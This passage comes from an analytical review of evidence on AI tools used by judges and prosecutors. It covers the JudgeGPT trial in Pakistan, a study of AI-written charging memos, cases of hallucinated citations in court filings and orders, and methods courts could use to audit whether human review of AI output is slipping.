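Judges assigned to targeted training sent about 212 more prompts than the control group (standard error 13), and judges assigned to access with general training sent about 25 more (standard error 9). Some judges with targeted training had the assistant for much longer, but the gap also appears over equal periods. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts each, and those with general training fewer than 50. Some of the difference came from the targeted course's assignments, which required AI.

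Monthly use of JudgeGPT rose when courses were running and fell afterwards. In March 2025, 692 people used it at least once, compared with 234 of the 1,531 people with accounts in May 2026.

About 55% of control judges who answered the follow-up survey said they used generative AI at least weekly, presumably through public chatbots. The trial therefore compares judges who had JudgeGPT with a control group that included both unaided judges and judges using other AI tools, which makes any effect on quality harder to detect.

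### Did the judges decide more cases?

Pakistan publishes case numbers by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues had to turn the assignment of judges into a measure of each district's exposure:

exposure = judges who got JudgeGPT and targeted training in March 2024 / all working judges in the district in 2023

They then compared case closures in 2024 with those in 2021 to 2023. If closures rose more in districts with higher exposure, they attributed the difference to the assistant and training. Their estimate was:

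extra cases per year = 9,239 × exposure

The estimate of 9,239 has a standard error of 600. In the median district, where exposure was about 20%, it corresponds to 1,848 extra cases a year, with a 95% interval of about 1,610 to 2,080. That is 6.3% of the average district's 29,200 cases. This comparison doesn't use the 182 control judges, because their course didn't start until 2025.

The comparison is also not fully random, because chance decided which volunteers got the assistant first but not how many judges volunteered in each district. Suppose two courts have 20 judges each, and 16 volunteer in one but four in the other. If half the volunteers in each court start in March, exposure is 40% in the first court and 10% in the second. The first court may also have a more energetic chief judge who pushes everyone to close cases. Mehmood and colleagues could deal with this by comparing districts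 with similar shares of volunteers. They report controlling for the numbers of working judges and vacant posts, but this doesn't solve the problem. They reply that exposure was not significantly related to districts' characteristics before the trial.

Case closures across the country rose by 50% between 2023 and 2024, from 3.3 million to almost 5 million, which makes the assistant's effect even harder to isolate. The analysis adjusts for this rise by subtracting the same number of cases from every district, but closures would normally increase by more in a large court than in a small one. If high-exposure districts tended to be larger, ordinary growth would look like an effect of the assistant.

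A chart in the paper suggests that differences in district size distorted the comparison. After Mehmood and colleagues subtract each district's usual level and the national average for the year, low-exposure districts cluster around 10,000 cases below zero, while many high-exposure districts are up to 20,000 above. An effect of about 1,800 cases can't explain a gap that large, but differences in size could. The average district closed about 14,000 more cases in 2024 than in 2023, so a small court that went from 8,000 cases to 12,000 would appear to have fallen 10,000 behind.

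The exposure figures may also contain errors. Exposure is a share of judges, so it can't exceed 1, but the paper's summary statistics list a maximum of 48 and a standard deviation of 4.89. The main text uses a standard deviation of 0.20. This could be a mistake in one table, but the small standard error of 600 suggests that the extreme values also entered the analysis. Given how much closures vary, a standard deviation of 0.20 across 118 districts should produce a standard error of very roughly 9,000, while a standard deviation of 4.89 should produce one of about 400. If the extreme values were used, the result could depend heavily on a few districts with impossible exposure figures.

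Mehmood and colleagues' estimate stayed positive when they left out one region at a time. When they randomly reshuffled exposure 1,000 times, the real estimate was far from most of the reshuffled ones. They also found a positive effect when they compared districts above and below the median exposure, which limits the influence of extreme values. None of these checks removes the problem of district size. The researchers also tried replacing exposure with the logarithm of the number of judges who had the assistant. Taken literally, that result means that doubling this number adds about 15,000 cases a year, half of an average district's output, which is hard to believe as an effect of a chatbot.

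The main estimate also implies a very large effect per judge. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that each judge with the assistant decided about 462 extra cases a year, a 33% increase. This is more than two extra cases for every prompt the average judge sent, including prompts for homework. The assistant may have helped judges close more cases, but these data don't show how many. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* features a return of $38.50 per dollar, which depends on the same estimate.

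### Did quality fall?

Mehmood and colleagues checked whether quality fell by looking at appeals and the text of judgments. In the median district, appeals fell by about 0.17 per 1,000 resolved cases, less than 1% of the average rate, with a 95% interval from a fall of 0.36 to a rise of 0.02. They call the fall suggestive because it doesn't survive their strictest correction for testing several outcomes. The analysis uses the same exposure figures as the analysis of case closures, so the interval may be much too narrow.

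Appeals have general weaknesses as a measure, and these figures provide almost no evidence about criminal cases. The average district recorded about 460 civil appeals a year but only 10 criminal ones, although criminal cases made up more than half of the cases resolved. The data also end too early, in December 2024, and the judges got the assistant only that March. Appeals against decisions from late in the year may therefore be missing, and some of the appeals counted concern decisions made before March.

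Mehmood and colleagues collected roughly 4,000 judgments to assess written quality. The table shows the estimated effects on judges who actually used the assistant, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Control average | Effect with targeted training | Effect with general training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classified as AI-generated | 15% | +8.5 points (0 to 17) | +28 points (−4 to 60) |
| Length in words | 1,848 | −104 (−537 to 328) | +427 (−1,279 to 2,133) |
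| References to statutes and precedents | 7.4 | −2.9 (−8.9 to 3.1) | −2.6 (−16.4 to 11.2) |
| Later judgment preferred to earlier one | 42% | +17 points (0 to 34) | +40 points (−26 to 106) |

Readability didn't change measurably either. Mehmood and colleagues also used a model to score the judgments for bias against women and in favour of Islam, and found no significant effect.

The paper correctly concludes that there is little evidence that quality deteriorated, but the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a substantial deterioration. References to statutes and precedents fell by 40% in the group with targeted training, though this could easily be due to chance. A test of both groups together, designed for data like these, did find a significant effect on references (p = 0.037), but in a second version of the analysis the change was not significant. Fewer references might mean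 less padding or less research.

The writing results cover at most 259 judges, one in six of those in the trial, and the paper doesn't give the number from each group. A separate table covers 286 judges who responded after the course: 265 with targeted training, five with general training and access, and 16 in the control group. If the writing sample has a similar mix, its comparisons depend on very few control judges.

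The judges also submitted these judgments themselves as part of the course. Judges who have just learned to polish their writing with AI may submit the judgments they polished most, so a random sample would have been much better. Mehmood and colleagues originally planned to use random samples of 50 judgments from before and after the training, supplied by the national judicial academy. According to the published paper, they relied on course submissions because Pakistan doesn't systematically digitise lower-court judgments.

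Mehmood explains in Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026) that a language model graded the writing because there were too many judgments for legal experts to evaluate. The model preferred the later judgment in 59% of comparisons for judges with the assistant and targeted training, and in 42% for the control group. About half of that difference comes from the control group falling below 50%. The control group took a course on law and technology, which seems unlikely to have made their writing worse. Their low figure may reflect chance or the way the model handled ties, and either would exaggerate the benefit of the assistant.

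Ratings of writing also can't show whether judges checked JudgeGPT's answers, and the researchers don't report how often judges opened the footnotes. In their original registration, they proposed matching each judge's rulings to the chatbot's output, but the paper includes no such comparison. Researchers could usefully look for invented or misdescribed cases in the chatbot's answers, then see which ones appeared in the judgments.

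### Where did the time come from?

Mehmood and colleagues considered whether judges had closed more cases by working harder. Judges with the assistant and targeted training reported about half an hour more legal research a week than the control group (standard error 1.1 hours), and their workload and work-life balance were about the same. The researchers conclude that longer hours don't explain the extra cases, and add that rushed decisions would probably have led to more appeals.

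If hours stayed the same and cases rose, however, judges must have spent less time on each case. Before the trial, judges reported about 16 hours a week of research and writing and 115 decisions a month, or roughly 37 minutes per decision. If output rose by the 33% that Mehmood and colleagues calculate, this would fall to about 27 minutes. Judges might have saved those ten minutes by typing less or by reading less of the file, but the survey had no question about this. If the true increase in output was much smaller, the reduction in time per decision was smaller too, and so was the benefit.

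### What did judges ask for, and did training help?

The chat logs are the best evidence of how judges used the assistant. Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to classify conversations by task and by the judge's apparent intention. On average, about 40% of a judge's conversations included an open legal question, such as whether a plaintiff must appear in person to file a family suit. About 17% involved improving text the judge had already written, and 15% generating new text.

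About 18% of conversations were "substantive delegation", in which the judge asked JudgeGPT to choose an outcome, supply the reasoning or write an opinion with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over a family business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?" In a similar share, the judge had already made the decisions and wanted only help with the text.

These figures are imperfect measures of delegation. The classifying model was given only the judges' prompts, not JudgeGPT's answers or any record of what the judges did with them. The judge in the brothers' case may have wanted a second opinion after reading the whole file, or may have copied the answer into the ruling. Even a grammar correction can change a sentence's legal meaning. Some of the conversations were probably homework.

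Targeted training shifted judges' use of JudgeGPT towards improving text and summarising documents, and away from open legal questions. The course had warned them that JudgeGPT was especially likely to invent answers to such questions. Judges who took the course also gave it more tasks in which they had already made the decisions. This change is sensible because a corrected paragraph is much quicker to verify than an answer about the law. Using it more for summaries is less clearly an improvement, because omissions are hard to find.

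Targeted training changed the share of risky requests but probably did not reduce their number. Judges who received it sent more than 200 prompts each in their first 40 weeks. If about 40% were open legal questions, each judge asked at least 80. Judges with general training sent fewer than 50 prompts of any kind, so those with targeted training probably asked more open questions in total and had more answers to verify.

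Whether they verified them better is unknown. An October 2024 entry in the AEA RCT Registry describes a warning about hallucinations that judges with access and general training would see in JudgeGPT. The published paper doesn't mention this warning, but it reports that every group received some guidance on safe use. The trial therefore can't show what happens when judges get an assistant without any warnings. In a ruling reported by Nukta, a Pakistani court warned of automation bias and urged judges to "trust-but-verify". Skitka's experiments suggest that such instructions may achieve little by themselves. Six lectures with practice might do more, but finding out would require a test with planted errors.

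Mehmood and colleagues warn in their ethics appendix that giving judges access to the assistant without training may reduce the quality of their opinions, but they estimate a positive effect on quality for that group. The estimate is far too uncertain to support either view. Judges in that group may have put more AI-generated text into their judgments than those with targeted training (28 points above the control group, compared with 8.5), but this difference could be due to chance.

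The Decoder reports that most of the gains disappear without training. That is true of gains in use of the assistant, but the trial did not separately estimate how access to it with general training affects case closures. Mehmood and colleagues say they had only one year of court data after the rollout began, and the judges with general training started in 2025, after those data end.

### How the claims changed after registration

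When Mehmood and colleagues registered the trial in January 2024, they expected about 800 judges in two groups, one of which would get the assistant later. Their primary outcomes were participation, use, the quality of judgments, and judges' opinions of AI and its effect on productivity. The May 2024 version of the registration listed case closures as a secondary outcome, to be studied "if and when" data became available. In the published paper, case closures are the main evidence that the assistant raises output.

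Departing from the plan doesn't make the result wrong. The researchers list their departures and explain that working with the judiciary gave them access to data they didn't have when they registered the trial. But the plan specified regressions for judges, not the exposure formula for districts, so the researchers had more freedom in choosing how to analyse closures. The paper also doesn't report case length, the number of hearings, the share of cases dismissed or how often each side won, all of which the registration mentioned. Those figures would help show whether judges closed the extra cases by hearing them properly or by dismissing more of them.

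### Would other courts get the same results?

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and its trial judges have little help with research or drafting. A language-model assistant may save more time there than in a court where clerks already do this work. It may also harm quality less than in a court where judges normally read the whole file, because a judge who decides 115 cases a month already has little time for careful checking.

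Language may matter as well. Pakistani courts use English, which is not the first language of most Pakistanis, so help with grammar and style is probably worth more to these judges than to judges in London or New York. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2026), in *JudgeGPT*, compare AI in the courts of Brazil, China and the United States, and also emphasise governance, data infrastructure and local conditions. (Despite its title, their article is not about the Pakistani assistant.)

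The Decoder argues that the productivity gains are probably a minimum, because newer models write better and make things up less often than GPT-4. That may be true of the models, but the argument assumes that the original estimate is sound. With better models, judges may also catch a smaller share of errors, because errors are rarer, and may be willing to delegate more than the judges in this trial did, including whole judgments.

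## What is known about prosecutors, and why are they harder to study?

Researchers know very little about how carefully prosecutors check AI output. The largest study of AI-written charging memos tested a language model and had no human participants. The best-documented mistakes come from court filings, which outsiders can check much more easily than a decision to charge.

### What prosecutors use AI for

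The district attorney's office in Salt Lake County, Utah, uses AI for evidence review and legal research. In KSL's *Salt Lake County prosecutors using AI to review evidence* (2026), District Attorney Sim Gill gives the example of five officers who each record 45 minutes of body-camera video at one scene. The software turns nearly four hours of footage into searchable transcripts and flags moments that may matter, and a prosecutor then watches those moments. As with file summaries, anything the tool fails to flag may go unseen. Gill says his lawyers must also read the legal sources the AI finds, and that the office doesn't use AI to write motions.

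Some products even draft the charging decision. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo, 2026) describes one called ProsecutionAI, which is advertised as producing a first draft of potential charges and cutting a day of work to an hour. The paper also reports that some prosecutors already use AI to draft charging documents and summarise arrest reports.

AI may also have written part of the file that the prosecutor is checking. According to ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*, some Arizona police officers use software that drafts their arrest reports from body-camera audio. A prosecutor who checks an AI summary against such a report may need the recording to find an error that both contain. One court commissioner there released a drunk-driving suspect because he couldn't tell how much of the officer's report AI had written.

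### Why their errors are harder to see

Judges usually give reasons for their rulings, and the losing side can appeal. Pulvino and colleagues point out that American prosecutors' offices rarely face outside review of their decisions, and that the law requires them to disclose little or nothing about their reasoning.

Decisions not to charge are the hardest to examine. Suppose an AI summary leaves out the only witness who identified the suspect, and the prosecutor drops the case. No defendant will object, and there will be no hearing where the witness might appear. Dropped cases also generate fewer documents, so researchers have less to examine.

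If the summary leaves out an alibi witness instead, the prosecutor may charge an innocent person, who has every reason to object. But guilty pleas account for 97% of federal convictions and 94% of state convictions, according to a 2012 Supreme Court decision that Pulvino and colleagues cite. A defendant may plead guilty without a trial, before anyone tests the evidence, and the office will then count the case as a success in its statistics. American prosecutors must also disclose important evidence that favours the defendant, and one who never learned of the alibi witness may fail to do so.

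Even when a case does reach court, the court filings don't show why the prosecutor chose a particular charge. The New Atlantis' *How to Keep AI From Destroying Prosecution*, an essay co-written by a former trial attorney, describes a 2021 case in Albuquerque in which someone fired from a car near a sheriff's deputy. Early news reports said the deputy's car was hit several times, but no shot had hit it. The prosecutor charged aggravated assault rather than attempted murder because she doubted she could prove an intent to kill. Her reasoning appears in neither the complaint nor the indictment. If an AI summary had repeated the false claim, attempted murder would have looked easier to prove, and an outsider reading the indictment could not have traced the charge back to the summary.

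Local policy also makes these decisions harder to score. Some offices decline to charge minor shoplifting and others charge it routinely, so the same recommendation can be right in one county and wrong in another.

### What 140,000 AI-written memos showed

Pulvino and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to write more than 140,000 memos on whether to prosecute. The study measures what a reviewer of those memos would have to notice. No prosecutors took part, so it doesn't show whether they would notice it.

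The researchers used 20 real arrest reports from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City on shoplifting, petty theft and drug offences. For each report, they wrote a second version with a legal flaw. Eight flaws were minor (such as a small inconsistency), four were moderate, and eight were severe (such as an unconstitutional search or a misidentified suspect). They also varied the suspect's name in each report, using 15 names common among black men and 15 common among white men, and stated his race.

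They then used four prompts. The model was told that it was helping either a prosecutor or a defence lawyer, and it got either short or detailed instructions. They ran every combination 30 times because the model's answers vary. Each memo came with a score, on which anything above 50 out of 100 meant a recommendation to prosecute. Their regression implies these average scores for a black suspect:

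| Flaw in the police report | Prosecutor, short prompt | Prosecutor, detailed prompt | Defence, short prompt | Defence, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88 | 80 | 85 | 74 |
| Minor | 85 | 76 | 83 | 70 |
| Moderate | 85 | 74 | 83 | 68 |
| Severe | 60 | 49 | 70 | 39 |

Race made almost no difference to the scores. White suspects scored less than half a point higher, which was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Minor and moderate flaws lowered the scores by only a few points. A severe flaw lowered them a great deal, but with the short prosecutor's prompt the average score still favoured prosecution.

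Some memos were worse than the averages suggest. In one report, police had stopped a man only because he was handing out flyers on a public sidewalk, then searched him and found crack cocaine. The model recommended prosecution because of the seriousness of the offence, without flagging that the search was probably unlawful. A prosecutor who read only that memo would have no reason to question the search. In another drug case, the model wrote that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine but still predicted a prosecution. A careful reader could catch that mistake from the memo alone.

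Pulvino and colleagues found that when a memo did mention a legal problem, the model still recommended prosecution 36% of the time. That figure is rough because they identified these memos using a list of keywords. The list omitted "unlawful" and "suppress" but included "accused" and "weak", which can also appear in a memo about a sound case.

They call the pattern a "prosecutorial default bias". The evidence for this is good where the police report had a severe flaw, because most lawyers would agree that those cases had serious problems. It is weaker for the unaltered reports. All of them involved an arrest, and no prosecutors scored the same reports, so nobody knows how far the model's score of 80 is from a typical prosecutor's view. The model gave an average score of 70.9 to a case about $13 of shoplifted goods. Many offices would now dismiss such a case or send it to a diversion programme,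 but the model had no information about local policy.

A high score on the defence prompts may also have been an accurate forecast rather than a bias, because those prompts asked what the prosecutor was likely to do. It is also unclear whether short instructions made the model harsher, because the prosecutor's prompts differed in more than length. The short one asked for a score out of 10 and offered only charging or dismissal, while the detailed one asked for a score out of 100 and mentioned diversion.

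The study is smaller than the number of memos suggests. All of them come from 20 reports and 20 altered versions, so the result for moderate flaws depends on four edits. GPT-3.5-Turbo is also far behind the models offices can use today. Pulvino and colleagues reply that newer models will have biases of their own. That is a good reason to test newer models, but it isn't evidence that they are biased in the same direction.

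Pulvino and colleagues worry that such memos would push prosecutors towards charging because of automation bias. They cite Skitka's simulator work and the Virginia sentencing study, but neither involved prosecutors or written arguments. A busy prosecutor might follow the memo, or might soon learn that the tool always recommends charging and stop reading the recommendation.

### Tests in prosecutors' offices

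There may be no published trial that measures how often serving prosecutors catch an AI tool's mistakes. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales, has a strong reason to want faster tools. Its caseload has more than doubled since the pandemic, according to Computing's *'A really heavy appetite'*.

The CPS has piloted a tool that drafts routine letters and emails. According to Government Transformation's *CPS trials AI tool to transform routine correspondence*, the tool combines GPT-4 with fixed templates and draws on the case management system, and about 30 trained staff review and edit its drafts before sending them. Officials hope it will save time and improve the quality and consistency of letters.

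Staff could measure checking quite easily in a pilot like this by comparing each letter with the case record and counting the wrong dates or names that got through. But researchers could learn little from the results about charging decisions, because the case system contains no right answers to compare those decisions with.

### The errors in Nevada County

*AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026, CalMatters) reported that a California appeals court had decided to appoint a judge to investigate errors in four criminal cases. Over two months in late 2025, prosecutors in this small county used generative AI to write or proofread court documents, then filed them with false statements. CalMatters describes these as among the only known cases of their kind involving American public prosecutors.

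The errors came to light when Kyle Kjoller challenged his pretrial detention. The prosecution's brief cited eight cases, of which three did not exist and three others contained nothing like what the brief claimed, according to *California Courts Send Clear Message* (Toral, 2026). Civil Rights Corps, a nonprofit that represents Kjoller, reports in *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* that its lawyers then found serious citation errors in three more of the office's cases. It also reports that the appeals court eventually agreed that Kjoller's detention was unlawful.

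The prosecutor first said she had done her research too fast, and her office then called the mistakes "scrivener's errors" (slips in copying). The appeals court twice refused to impose sanctions, but in January 2026 the state's Supreme Court told it to have the district attorney explain why sanctions weren't warranted. In February the office admitted that the citations bore "all the markings" of AI hallucinations. A survey relying on offices to report their own AI errors would have recorded this one as human error for months.

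Even the prosecutor who handled three of the four cases cannot say with certainty which errors came from AI, which from her own drafting and which from the effects of an illness. In a sworn declaration, she said that she did not know AI could insert invented cases when she used it to edit documents, and that her supervisor had urged prosecutors to use AI without giving them a policy or training. The district attorney told CBS News that the office had taken corrective measures and would work with the court's investigator (*Nevada County DA faces scrutiny after prosecutors allegedly used generative AI*).

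In these cases, false citations got past whatever checks the office had. We can't tell from them how often this happens, because nobody has published how many filings the office prepared with AI. The office says an audit covering 18 months found no pattern of AI errors beyond the four cases, but CalMatters could not establish whether the office had made the audit public.

A researcher at another office might count few such errors because few people look for them. An independent database lists more than 130 court filings in California with AI-generated falsehoods, mostly by people other than prosecutors. That may be because prosecutors are more careful, or because their opponents have less time to check. Kjoller's lawyers told the California Supreme Court that the county's public defenders have less than half the district attorney's budget and can't check every citation, the Daily Journal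 reports. One of his lawyers sought $23,000 for the time spent uncovering the errors, according to the ABA Journal. An invented citation is also about the easiest AI error to prove.

### A charging study that offices could run

Researchers could test prosecutors directly with closed files, which avoids putting live cases at risk. They would pick files that contain a fact strong enough to rule out a charge, such as a credible alibi or a negative drug test, and change the names. They would then run the office's AI tool on each file many times, as Pulvino and colleagues did with police reports, and keep one summary that includes the fact and one that omits it. This would test prosecutors on omissions the tool actually makes. If the tool never omitted the fact, the researchers would have to delete it from a summary themselves.

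The study would randomly assign each prosecutor either the full file alone or a summary with a link to the full file. The summary group must be able to open the file, because otherwise the study would measure the damage done by a bad summary rather than whether prosecutors check it. The study would also randomly choose which of the two summaries each of them sees for each case. By the earlier calculation, about 60 prosecutors with six omissions each in the summary group would be enough to detect a large decline, so several offices would probably have to take part.

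Suppose the results for these files were as follows:

| What the prosecutor received | Wrongly charged |
|---|---|
| Full file only | 30% |
| Complete summary and full file | 20% |
| Summary without the key fact, and full file | 65% |

Over-reliance would be 65 − 30 = 35 percentage points. But complete summaries would have prevented some wrongful charges, perhaps because people overlook an alibi on page 140 of a long file. If the tool leaves out the key fact in a share *q* of such files, the two effects balance when:

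0.20(1 − *q*) + 0.65*q* = 0.30, so *q* ≈ 22%

Below that rate, the office would wrongly charge fewer of these people with the tool than without it. The researchers could also estimate *q* by running the tool repeatedly.

Some files should have the opposite problem, with a summary that leaves out strong evidence of guilt. Otherwise a prosecutor who distrusted the tool and declined every case would get a perfect score. The researchers could also include a recommendation to charge in half of the summaries, chosen at random, to test whether it makes prosecutors more likely to charge.

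Before the experiment, a panel of senior prosecutors and defence lawyers from other offices would read the full files without AI and decide independently which charges were defensible. The two groups will probably disagree about some files, so the study should report results separately by each group's standard. The panel would later score the participants' decisions without knowing who had an AI summary. All participants would list their decision and the main evidence on each side on the same short form, so that polished AI prose couldn't reveal who had a summary.

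The form would show whether a prosecutor had found the missing fact, even if she decided to charge anyway. A log of the pages she opened would help distinguish prosecutors who never looked at the alibi from those who read it and didn't see that it mattered.

An office might hesitate to take part because its closed files include real convictions. If the panel concludes that nobody should have charged a man who is now in prison, the office has to act on that finding. It should agree before the study starts on who will reopen the case and tell his lawyer.

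## How can a court or prosecutor's office tell whether review is slipping once a tool is in use?

The most reliable way for a court or prosecutor's office to tell is to re-read a random sample of finished decisions at regular intervals and count the errors that got through. In the best-known cases so far, courts learned of AI errors in their own orders only because an opposing lawyer or a higher court noticed them. Those cases show that unchecked AI output can end up in a court order, but not how often this happens.

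### AI errors in judges' orders

On 20 July 2025, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His order named eleven plaintiffs and two defendants who were not in the complaint, and cited declarations from four people who didn't exist or had never taken part. Those counts come from the appeals court's opinion, as quoted in PJ Media's *October’s Dishonorable Judicial Conduct Award Goes to a DEI Judge* (2026), a column hostile to the judge. The state attorney general's office noticed the errors and listed them in a motion, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*.

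Wingate (2025) explained in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI tool, to help draft the order. Drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including a citation check, but the court posted this one before that review.

A skipped review explains the errors in the first order but not the one in its replacement. Wingate issued the replacement on 23 July, after the state had pointed out the mistakes, but it cited a ruling that doesn't exist, according to *Appeals Court Allows Mississippi Ban On DEI, Removes Judge Over AI Use* (Stieber, 2026). Wingate's letter doesn't mention that citation or say how anyone checked the replacement. In October 2026, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the Fifth Circuit (the federal appeals court for the region) overturned his later injunction and sent the case to a different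 judge. The court also strongly criticised his legal reasoning, so the AI errors were only part of its complaint.

Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft independently, and his staff attach a printed copy of every case cited. The printouts should expose an invented case, but someone would have to compare the order with the complaint to notice an invented plaintiff.

In New Jersey, federal judge Julien Neals withdrew an opinion in a securities case. Neals (2025) writes that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission or disclosure, and that this draft too had reached the docket before its usual review. Defence lawyers wrote to the court 22 days later. Grassley (2025), a letter from the senator who questioned both judges, lists the errors the lawyers found: quotations attributed to the defendants that they said they had never made, quotations missing from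 the decisions cited, and wrong outcomes for cited cases. Neals had banned AI for research and drafting, but only verbally. A court that monitored only its approved tools would have had no record of the intern's use of ChatGPT.

An Oklahoma state judge told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research and that an order he drafted cited two cases that don't exist, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's newsletter. The simplest check, looking up the cases, failed. The newsletter doesn't say who noticed the false citations.

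False citations can also reach a judge through a prosecutor. In a Georgia murder case, the trial judge's order denying a new trial apparently repeated cases from the prosecutor's proposed order. At a hearing, the state's chief justice told the prosecutor that at least five of the cited cases didn't exist and at least five more didn't support the point made (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Georgia Court Order Apparently Included AI-Hallucinated Cases, Copied from Prosecutor's Proposed Order*, 2026). Both the prosecutor and the judge failed to catch the errors, and each may have assumed that the other had checked. In March 2026, a California appeals court reprimanded a trial judge for signing an order without checking the parties' citations, according to a judge interviewed in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026).

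### Why these cases don't give an error rate

To calculate an error rate, we would need to know how many decisions judges made with AI and how many of those contained errors, including errors nobody found. Suppose ten faulty orders come to light. The error rate is 0.1% if judges used AI for 10,000 orders and people found every faulty one, but 10% if judges used it for 1,000 orders and people found only a tenth of the faulty ones.

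The errors that come to light are also unusual. In Mississippi, New Jersey and Nevada County, the other side had lawyers with a strong reason to read closely, and all these cases involved invented or misdescribed material rather than omissions.

Even the counts of known errors vary widely. In February 2026, in a case about a lawyer's false citations, the Fifth Circuit (2026) cited a database of 239 American cases in which lawyers had submitted AI hallucinations. Two months later, a law professor quoted by Saxena estimated that there had been 1,000 or more incidents in federal courts alone. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that it knew of such incidents anecdotally but did not systematically track judges' responses to them at the national level.

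### Re-reading a random sample

The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts advises judges and staff to verify all AI output independently. To find out whether they do, a court can run a small audit every few months:

1. Someone outside the team that made the decisions picks some at random. The sample should include decisions that staff say they made without AI, because of cases like the New Jersey intern's.
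2. A reader who had no part in the case gets the full file, but not the AI output or the signed decision. The reader fills in a checklist of the facts and legal requirements that the decision had to address.
3. A second person compares the checklist with the signed decision. If they differ on something important, a third reader settles it.
4. The court then compares the AI's original output with the same checklist, which shows what errors the reviewer faced. This works only if the court saved the output as the reviewer first saw it.

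Reasonable people disagree about bail and charging decisions, so an auditor can check whether the reviewer dealt with the important evidence rather than whether the auditor would have made the same decision.

Suppose a court makes 3,000 AI-assisted decisions a year and re-reads 200 of them. The AI output contained an important error in 20 cases. The reviewers corrected 12 of these, and the other 8 errors got into the signed decisions. (To keep the example simple, suppose the reviewers added no errors of their own.) The rate of faulty decisions in the sample is 8/200, or 4%. A common formula for the 95% confidence interval, called the Wilson interval, is:

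[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the rate in the sample, *n* is the sample size and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.04 and *n* = 200, the interval runs from 2.0% to 7.7%, or about 60 to 230 faulty decisions a year. This estimate is imprecise, but the court could learn far less from complaints.

The error-detection rate is 12/20, or 60%. Because it depends on only 20 errors, its interval is much wider, from 39% to 78%.

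An audit that finds no errors doesn't prove that there are none. As a rule of thumb, if *n* randomly chosen decisions contain no errors, the court can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. A small prosecutor's office that re-reads 60 randomly chosen files and finds nothing wrong could still have errors in up to about 5% of its files.

The court also needs a comparison with unaided work, since the Los Angeles debt cases had similar rates of serious defects with and without the AI tool. If the court introduces the tool in stages, it can audit aided and unaided work from the same months.

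### Has review got worse over time?

A court can compare its first audits with later ones, but it should compare error-detection rates as well as the share of faulty decisions. The share of faulty decisions can stay the same even when reviewers catch a smaller share of the AI's errors. Suppose the AI's error rate falls from 10% to 5% after the vendor updates the model, while the share of faulty decisions stays at 4%. Reviewers let through 4 of every 10 errors before the update and 4 of every 5 after it, so their error-detection rate has fallen from 60% to 20%.

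To have an 80% chance of detecting a smaller decline, from 60% to 40%, the court needs about 94 AI errors from each period. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, that means re-reading about 940 decisions per period. At the 14 minutes per case that readers needed in the Los Angeles audit, reading each decision once would take about 220 hours per period.

Few offices will do that. They could pool their results with other offices that use the same tool, or mix closed files with planted errors into the ordinary queue, as described earlier. Planted errors also let the court keep the difficulty the same from the first month to the twelfth. With natural errors, an improved tool may leave only the hard ones, so reviewers would catch a smaller share even if they were just as careful.

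A court with two independent reviewers can also estimate how many errors both of them missed. Suppose that over a year one clerk finds 30 errors in AI-assisted drafts, a second clerk finds 24, and 18 of these are the same. The second clerk found 18 of the first clerk's 30, which suggests that she catches about 60% of errors. If so, her 24 are about 60% of the total:

estimated total = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

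Together the clerks found 36 different errors, so they probably missed about four. Wingate's new system could produce such figures if the second clerk sees the draft before the first clerk has corrected it. The estimate will be too low if some errors, such as omissions, are hard for everyone to find, so the court would still need the audit.

### What logs are good for

Logs take much less work than audits, and they cover every decision. A useful log would record when the AI output arrived, which sources the reviewer opened, what changed between the draft and the final text, and when the judge or prosecutor signed. Like other process measures, logs are better evidence that a reviewer skipped a check than that the reviewer did it well.

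That makes them most useful before a decision goes out. The Mississippi and New Jersey drafts both reached the docket without the usual review. A filing system that blocked orders until someone recorded a completed citation check could have stopped them. Wingate and Neals say that their citation-checking tools contain AI and that clerks have to verify the results, so the record should name the person who verified them.

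Logs can also help an office choose which decisions to re-read. If a prosecutor signed 40 memos last month without opening the files behind them, the office should re-read those memos first. But it has to report these targeted checks separately from the random sample, or its error rate will look worse than it is.

Staff may try to make their logs look good instead of reviewing carefully. A clerk who knows that the office counts opened sources can open every link in ten seconds and read none of them. Logs would be better used to find problems than to rate individual staff. Judges may also object to administrators seeing which pages they read before a ruling, so a court should decide in advance who can see the records.

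### The Learned Hand pilot in Los Angeles

In February 2026, the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing Learned Hand, an AI tool that summarises motions, writes research memos and drafts tentative rulings. About half a dozen civil judges got access, and the contract, worth just over $300,000, runs into early 2027, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*.

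The court told the newspaper that judges must "review and edit the draft" before adopting a tentative ruling, and that AI-assisted orders will go through an independent review before publication. The company's chief executive, Shlomo Klapper, says its Deep Verify feature checks every sentence of a draft order against its citations and gives the judge links to the sources. This should help catch invented cases, but how it would help catch omissions is less clear.

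Judges can also easily satisfy a duty to edit without checking anything. The county's district attorney, Nathan Hochman, and a judge outside the pilot both told the Los Angeles Times that a draft ruling could influence judges before they have formed their own view. The court could test this by asking judges to record a provisional conclusion before opening the draft in randomly chosen cases, and seeing whether they depart from the draft more often in those cases.

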